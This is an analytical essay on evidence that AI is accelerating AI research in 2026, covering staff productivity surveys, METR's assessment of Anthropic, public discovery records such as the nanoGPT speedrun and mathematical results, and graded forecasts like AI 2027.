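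To measure judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the researchers had chosen badly in every case, these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although a Claude judge may favour the kind of answer newer Claude models give.

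In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours making a breakthrough. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

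OpenAI added more detail in November, in a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). An average of these success rates would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, because the tasks that agents fail could hold up the rest.

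Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI researchers' use of agents grew about tenfold after July and that code per contributor rose about eightfold, much as at Anthropic. Yet the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. This is what one would expect if a shortage of chips rather than labour was limiting research, since researchers run experiments to find out whether their ideas work. But researchers may instead have been running larger or better-designed experiments, which a count would not show because it gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing the compute used per experiment.

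### What staff say about their own productivity

Staff can consider things that a count of code omits, such as whether the code was useful. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. This estimate covers only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excludes extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

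In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as highly as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely and calls such a gain "serial labor acceleration", meaning that each person works faster. This is worth more than adding people, because a team of four rarely works four times as fast as one person.

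Even accurate reports of faster work can overstate the gain in value. In METR's (2026) survey on how AI tools had changed people's work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. For example, a researcher who spends an hour with an AI agent building a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand has worked ten times as fast, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth ten hours.

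Developers in METR's first randomised trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. The error could be smaller, since the staff have far more experience with AI tools, or larger, since they are estimating their output rather than the time one task took.

A survey can still show change over time if people's errors stay about the same. METR's respondents, answering the same question about three dates, estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The increase seems to have been faster at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold uplift from internal models by the autumn,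 three times the median in the company's March poll. But the poll asked a set group of people a careful question and the later reports did not, so the threefold rise is much less reliable than a repeat of the poll would have been.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to calculate researchers' uplift from the amount of code they produce, without asking them. Kwa's conclusion, which some colleagues dispute, is that coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The simplest version of the argument treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

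research output = (code)^α × (other work)^(1−α)

Here α is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median guess among people asked. In this model, researchers keep dividing their time the same way however fast coding becomes. If AI helps only with coding, the amount of other work stays the same, and eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

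The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between coding and other work. (This is a different elasticity from σ in Whitfill and Wu's model, which concerns labour and compute.) Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa tries others. For each one, it is possible to work out how much faster coding must have become for researchers to choose to write eight times as much code:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research output |
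|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift depends little on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift time from coding to that work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code.

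The eightfold figure also rules out a strict bottleneck. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, making coding instantaneous would let researchers spend all their time on other work. That would double the other work, so they would want only twice as much code. Kwa doubts that coding has become 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it, so the elasticity is probably above 0.5. Anthropic could test this by recording how its researchers spend their time.

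The argument is more sensitive to its other assumptions, such as the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which is a guess. In the simple model, eight times the code implies an uplift of exactly 2 if that share was only a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusted for these extra lines using Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's engineers would have produced about 4.4 times as much code, for an uplift of 2.1. METR's Nate Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it could have very little value, which would leave around 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

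Kwa's best reply is about timing. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and later models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of the growth since then. The reply is weaker against low-value code, which people may produce more of as code gets easier to produce. It also doesn't rule out that much of the new code went into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but don't directly improve the next model.

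Kwa allows for some of these problems and estimates that AI gives researchers an uplift of about 2.5. Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers speeds up research by only about 1.8, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by "well short of" a factor of two, while its staff reported a fourfold gain.

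### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half METR employees working full time at the company. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic did not give METR unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models.

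Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved judged Anthropic to be improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier trend was about 15.5 points a year, as Anthropic had estimated in April, the new one is about 29. The interval accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about the method. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

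The estimate also depends on which companies' models are included, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing their scores with those of rival models hides some of the Anthropic models' progress. Tests on new benchmarks that no company had trained for would help decide between these explanations.

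Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in slope afterwards, but thinks the internal models METR added rule this out. dprkay notes that two of the internal models on the graph have the same dates as public ones and takes them to be different versions of the same models. If so, those two add little independent evidence about the trend.

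METR's most important conclusion for recursive self-improvement, and its least certain, is a guess that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the faster progress in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

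Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, according to Cotra, and its analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

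The public therefore has some evidence on how much Anthropic has sped up, but must largely rely on METR's judgement about why. That judgement deserves some weight because METR's team hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result. But METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might have widened the disagreement as easily as ended it.

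### More compute as an alternative

Lorica reports that METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause.

By a rough calculation, that growth would have needed three more doublings of effective compute a year, which multiplies the annual growth factor by eight. Going from 15.5 to 29 points a year is an increase of 13.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues put each doubling at 4.5 points. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, like the industry's, it would have had to grow about 36-fold a year instead. METR would find that hard to overlook. The points-per-doubling figure comes from Epoch AI's index, though, so it may not be accurate for Anthropic's.

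Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, since they have more ideas to test. Suppose AI doubles the labour of Anthropic's researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, this alone speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.46 (2^0.55). If the company then doubles its research compute to match, progress speeds up by a further factor of 1.37 (2^0.45), for a total factor of 2. On a log scale, 55% of the gain comes from AI labour and 45% from compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

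Anthropic had reason to raise research compute in step with labour, but this doesn't show that it did. The company may not have been able to, because its customers and large training runs also need chips. OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher stayed almost level, which would be consistent with the same constraint there. If Anthropic's research compute grew no faster than before, METR's 80% figure could still be correct.

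Which share to use also depends on the question. If AI made extra research compute worth buying, then AI helped cause the progress that the compute produced, and METR could reasonably count that progress. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the smaller share is the relevant one for that hypothesis.

The staff surveys offer a way to check METR's figure. Cotra points out that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments as well as labour, so researchers must speed up by even more. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires a researcher uplift of about 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps 10 after several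 months, because researchers will have used up the easier ideas.

The table below shows a similar calculation using Greenblatt's formula. It assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, that algorithms improved threefold a year before AI helped, and that compute for experiments grows no faster than before. It does not account for easy ideas running out.

| Uplift for researchers | Source of the figure | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of capability growth |
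|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for spring 2026 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution alone would have raised capability growth to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would require an uplift of about 6, well above Kwa's estimate and the March poll but only half of what staff reported by the autumn. METR's 80% figure refers to the acceleration at the time of its visit, so it could be right if AI became much more helpful over the summer. It is less plausible that AI caused most of the acceleration over the whole year since October 2025.

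### Did Anthropic's gains from reasoning come late?

Anthropic's acceleration appears in both Epoch AI's public index and the company's own. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024, but a year or more later. If so, AI agents may not have caused the acceleration, since nobody credited OpenAI's earlier speedup to agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

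Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's figure for Anthropic is also a 90% increase. If AI assistance had doubled the rate of progress on top of the gain from reasoning, nostalgebraist notes, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of progress has doubled only once.

The timing fits this explanation less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration that METR measured. The explanation could still be right, since a company can release a reasoning model long before it does large-scale reinforcement learning. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

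Pretraining loss is a better test because reinforcement learning barely changes it, so a late start on reasoning should have left Anthropic's loss falling at the old rate. If the loss did fall faster in 2026, as METR tentatively thinks, something other than the late start sped it up, though not necessarily AI assistance.

Another test is whether similar AI tools had similar effects at OpenAI. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusions. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and its researchers use agents heavily, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall much faster in 2026, but the capability indices show no break in trend at that time. The comparison would be fairer if anyone knew how much each company's agents contributed to its most important research.

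On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well and could explain much of its size. That is a reason to put AI's share of the acceleration below METR's 80%, but not near zero. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration.

The pace of progress in 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations. If the main cause is late adoption of a known method, the company should speed up once and then settle at the new pace. If the main cause is AI assistance, and models keep getting better at research, the pace should rise again. Anthropic has also caught up with OpenAI, so it has fewer of OpenAI's past gains left to copy.

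### Anthropic's own warning threshold

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

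In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version that was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

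In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its early November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

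METR had been more critical of an earlier report, which Anthropic published in February. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. It thought that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing of questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see.

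A threshold at exactly 2 is hard to apply when METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3. Crossing it would also be weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than the word "dramatic" suggests, because a fizzle could double the pace of progress just as easily. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so the company could meet it even if Tadepalli is right that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. These features are sensible in an early warning, which should come before anyone is sure, but they make it a poor test of the hypothesis.

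### What repeated assessments would need to show

A second assessment would be more useful than the first because it would show METR whether the pace had risen again. If the self-improvement loop is strengthening, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points in the year to October 2027, without faster growth in compute or staff. If it rises by about 29 points, the company has sped up once, as it would in a fizzle or if its gains from reasoning came late.

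A moderate change would be hard to detect. Given METR's confidence interval, the present slope could be about 23 to 43 points a year. An increase from 29 to 40 would fall within that range, so METR might need two more years of models to be confident of it. Another 1.9-fold increase, to about 55 points a year, would be obvious much sooner.

For a fair comparison, METR would also need to keep the same benchmarks, or show that new ones don't change the slope, and include unreleased models in every period. If unreleased models reach a given score two months before public models do, adding them only at the end of the series would raise the last scores by about 2.6 points at the old rate of progress. Over one year, that would look like a 17% acceleration.

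To separate AI's contribution from that of compute, METR would need to know how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments as well as for training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes regularly publishing figures on how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. The compute figures could settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. If compute for experiments had grown no faster than before while progress sped up, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong. If it had grown in step with researchers' uplift, AI labour would account for only about half of the speedup.

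Anthropic could also ask staff its March question again, in the same words. A rise in the answer from 4 to 12 would be much better evidence than informal remarks. The company could also ask them to list the last few advances that had improved a model and to judge whether, and when, each would have happened without AI. METR's current finding covers only well-specified tasks, so later assessments should include some measure of open-ended research.

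The same measurements at OpenAI would be especially useful because its gains from reasoning came earlier. If OpenAI's pace also rose, and rose more in the areas where it relied most on agents, late adoption of reasoning couldn't explain the speedup. If only Anthropic sped up, AI tools that both companies have would be a less likely cause.

Outsiders could still check some of this despite the redactions. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own risk teams'. If each evaluator estimated AI's share before seeing the others' figures, the public could at least learn whether people who had seen the evidence agreed. Anthropic could also publish the forecasts it showed METR, once it had released the model they described. The forecasts would then be less useful to competitors, and anyone could compare them with the model's actual scores.

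## The public record of discoveries

Outsiders can get around the companies' secrecy by counting public discoveries. If AI speeds up research, the number of software flaws found, theorems proved and algorithms improved should rise faster than before. In August 2026, METR published a test of this by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They collected all the public data series they could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

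Cunningham and Rush counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so their counts include discoveries by people who used AI without mentioning it and by agents that worked alone. But a rise in the counts could also come from more money or more interest in a field. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

### Software flaws and open problems

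The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. METR compared four widely used products or suppliers:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
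| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

Only two of cURL's nine flaws in 2025 were rated above low severity, compared with 14 of the 36 in 2026, so the extra flaws weren't all trivial. METR quotes the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come years after a flaw becomes public.

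Mathematics was harder to judge. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but the number of discoveries may not have grown as much. Lists of open problems are a better measure because people chose the problems before AI could solve them. METR found three AI-assisted solutions to problems on such lists in 2026. In one, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale had put on a list of problems for the 21st century.

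The other two solutions, one of them partial, were to problems on a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green. People had solved 13 problems on that list in seven years, or just under two a year. METR counted three new solutions in the eight months or so after Green's last revision, including one it didn't credit to AI. That is more than twice the old rate, but even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in that time.

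The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much longer and shows a surge of solutions credited to AI. METR treats the surge as very weak evidence because the list doesn't reliably record when people found the solutions. The rate of solutions had also risen in 2024, for reasons METR couldn't explain.

### Seven series of better algorithms

None of METR's seven series of algorithmic improvements had clearly steepened by August. For some of them, this means little. Gurobi, a company whose software solves scheduling and similar problems, tests one release a year and had no result for 2026 yet. The maintainers of MIPLIB, a public library of such problems, release improved solutions in batches. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia, doesn't allow GPUs, and its leaderboard hasn't changed since October 2023.

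The chess program Stockfish is better evidence. Testers play every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so any gain comes from software. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Its developers have credited a language model in only one update. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made comparable gains.

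The most theoretical series tracks ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Mathematicians lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only another 0.0024. As of August, people had found all of these proofs.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The remaining series is the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR also measured agents' expenditure horizons. It is the closest of the seven to AI research because contestants may change almost anything about how they train the model, although they must all use eight H100 chips. At least one of their inventions has been useful at much larger scale. The developers of the large open models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer (the rule for updating a model's parameters) that first appeared in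 the contest.

*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Four of the records credit an AI system, each alongside a person. According to the record times in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), these four cut training time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, less than 4% in total. That is about 6% of the progress between the first of them and March 2026.

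METR judged all four AI records to be fairly shallow, but so were many recent human records. One of the AI systems also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The records don't show how much people guided the systems or how often the systems failed. By August, AI was credited with five records, and METR quoted the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that, despite all the tokens used on the contest, there was "not much coming out of it yet".

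To tell whether the contest has sped up, it helps to have a long-run rate. METR cites an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 700 times as fast on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026, an average cut of about 7% a month. Karpathy's figure for the fall in cost, which Willison reports, is similar at 600-fold over seven years. The contest's own record has moved much less evenly:

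| Period | Record time | Average cut per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 29% |
| January to July 2025 | 3 minutes to about 175 seconds | under 1% |
| July to October 2025 | 175 to 140 seconds | 7% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 140 to 86 seconds | 9% |
| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | 3% |
| June to late October 2026 | 77 to 40 seconds | 14% |

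The first row is high because contestants were mostly importing techniques that AI researchers already used elsewhere. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the standstill in early 2025 and the recovery. METR thinks people could have used AI without crediting it during that recovery. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that AI research from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds, a bigger improvement than any of the four that METR classified.

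Then, at the end of October, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9. The method builds a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in the training text, using processors that had mostly sat idle during training. The model receives the most likely continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This change cut the time by a larger percentage than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

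The evidence that the series has accelerated depends on that one result. The average cut since July 2025 is 19% a month with it and about 9%, close to the long-run rate, without it. A larger model trained on far more text may already have learned many of the phrases in the table, so the trick might help it much less. One person's good idea can also produce a jump like this in any year, so I would want to see several more fast months before calling it a trend.

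The contest has a separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds and gives better evidence of what agents can do alone. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work by agents running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents tried about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 GPU hours and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

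People later went well past that. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 18 models, puts the human record at 2,600 steps. The best model, Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between a 3,290-step baseline and the human record. Newer models did much better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 had closed 16% and Fable 5 had closed 41%.

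### The results of autumn 2026

METR's findings on mathematics and algorithms were out of date within three months. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered ω to 9/4, or 2.25. This drop of 0.12 is about 50 times as large as all the previous progress since 2010. It is also the last in the series, because on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω can't go any lower, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

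In August 2026, METR said that solutions to the seven Millennium Prize Problems were too sparse to show a trend, since people had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. AI then solved two in less than three months. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. At the earlier rate of one solution in 26 years, two would come in the same year about once every 1,400 years. That rate is very rough because it is based on a single solution, but two in one year would be unusual under any reasonable correction.

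People contributed to both results, though it is hard to say how much. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis but said, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Discoveries in mathematics have clearly accelerated, but this doesn't show that AI capabilities have, because steady improvement can also produce a sudden burst of discoveries. Suppose that 50 open problems would each take a team of experts between two and four years, and that the length of project AI can handle doubles every four months. AI would solve none of them until it could handle two-year projects, and could then solve all 50 within another four months, even though the doubling time had never changed.

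### Why some fields sped up first

METR suggests four reasons why AI might have accelerated some fields more than others: spending, difficulty, disclosure and data quality.

Spending differs widely between fields. Anthropic announced in April that it would give away up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while METR values all the human labour in the nanoGPT speedrun up to April 2026 at about $250,000. If spending explains the gap, a big enough budget should steepen a flat series. Prime Intellect used 14,000 GPU hours and reduced the number of steps by only 2%, which is mild evidence against this, but nobody has publicly spent close to $100 million on the speedrun. A fairer test would give the same models equal budgets in several fields and compare their gains with what people achieve for the same money.

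Some fields may be harder for AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. METR included both vulnerability discovery and optimisation in this group, so ease of verification can't by itself explain why only one of them surged. An experimenter could isolate difficulty by keeping the budget fixed and changing the model. Prime Intellect's 24-hour results come close to such a test, and they suggest that the optimizer track is quickly becoming easier for AI. However, some of the improvement could come from memorisation if newer models saw other contestants' solutions during training.

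The autumn results can't separate the effect of spending from that of problem difficulty. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about 100 years of continuous work, so OpenAI used far more AI labour than most mathematicians could afford. It also used newer models. Giving an older model the same budget on a comparable unsolved problem would show whether the budget or the newer models mattered more.

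Disclosure probably matters most for AI research, because a company that finds a better way to train models gains an advantage by keeping it secret, whereas publishing a proof of a famous theorem brings prestige. METR also notes that Anthropic limited Fable 5's usefulness for frontier language-model development, including work on pretraining pipelines. Public series could therefore look flat partly because the public's version of the model is weaker at AI research than the company's. Anthropic could test this by running Fable 5 on nanoGPT with and without the restriction. The restriction can't have severely limited Fable 5 on the optimizer track, where it beat every other model.

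Poor data could hide an acceleration in Gurobi's yearly figures or MIPLIB's batches, but is unlikely to hide one in Stockfish, which is tested constantly. Researchers could deal with this by choosing in advance which data series to track and by recording when each discovery was made, since publication can come months later.

### From theorems to training runs

The mathematical results matter for AI research because they show that language models can do more than repeat or recombine what people already know. People could still respectably doubt this in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that, as far as he knew, these models had not "made a single new discovery". A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can plausibly also find new ways to train models.

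But testing an idea about training costs much more than checking a proof. A program such as Lean can check each step of a proof, and a proof that passes needs no further test. Even on nanoGPT, with its short training runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. METR attributes some of this to an inefficient setup, but the share could also be high at a company, where compute may be the bottleneck. Much of AI research also has no agreed score, and agents did badly on that kind of work in the shadow evaluations.

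A discovery also has to improve the next AI system before it can strengthen the feedback loop. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make Claude faster to train. Even the matrix result may have little practical effect, because ω describes enormous matrices, and a method with a lower exponent can be slower at the sizes AI chips handle. But AI has also found practical improvements to matrix multiplication. METR cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and reduced total training time by 1%.

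For these reasons, the mathematical record is strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, but weak evidence that AI research is accelerating itself. Improvements in training on fixed hardware would be more informative, especially if AI found them and they still worked in much larger models. Companies may keep such improvements secret, but developers of open models publish many of their methods, as they did when they adopted the Muon optimizer. If these developers began adopting one AI-discovered training method after another, outsiders could measure how much compute each saved and whether the savings were growing.

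## Dated forecasts and market prices

People usually decide what a discovery or a trend break means after they have seen it. A dated forecast commits its author to a prediction before the outcome is known, and the dates of several AI forecasts have now passed. The most useful forecasts are risky predictions that people with rival views would not have made.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast from people who expect an explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, the leading AI company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year, so the most important predictions aren't due yet. The scenario was also faster than the team expected. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already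 2028 and that other members had later ones. An explosion in 2029 would therefore miss the scenario's date without surprising the team much.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, checked the early predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some were too fast and others slightly too slow:

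| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about compute, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category instead.

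Other forecasters made similar mistakes in a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. They expected a top SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Most of these measures are poor tests of an intelligence explosion, because anyone who expected AI to become a popular tool would also have predicted rising scores and revenue.

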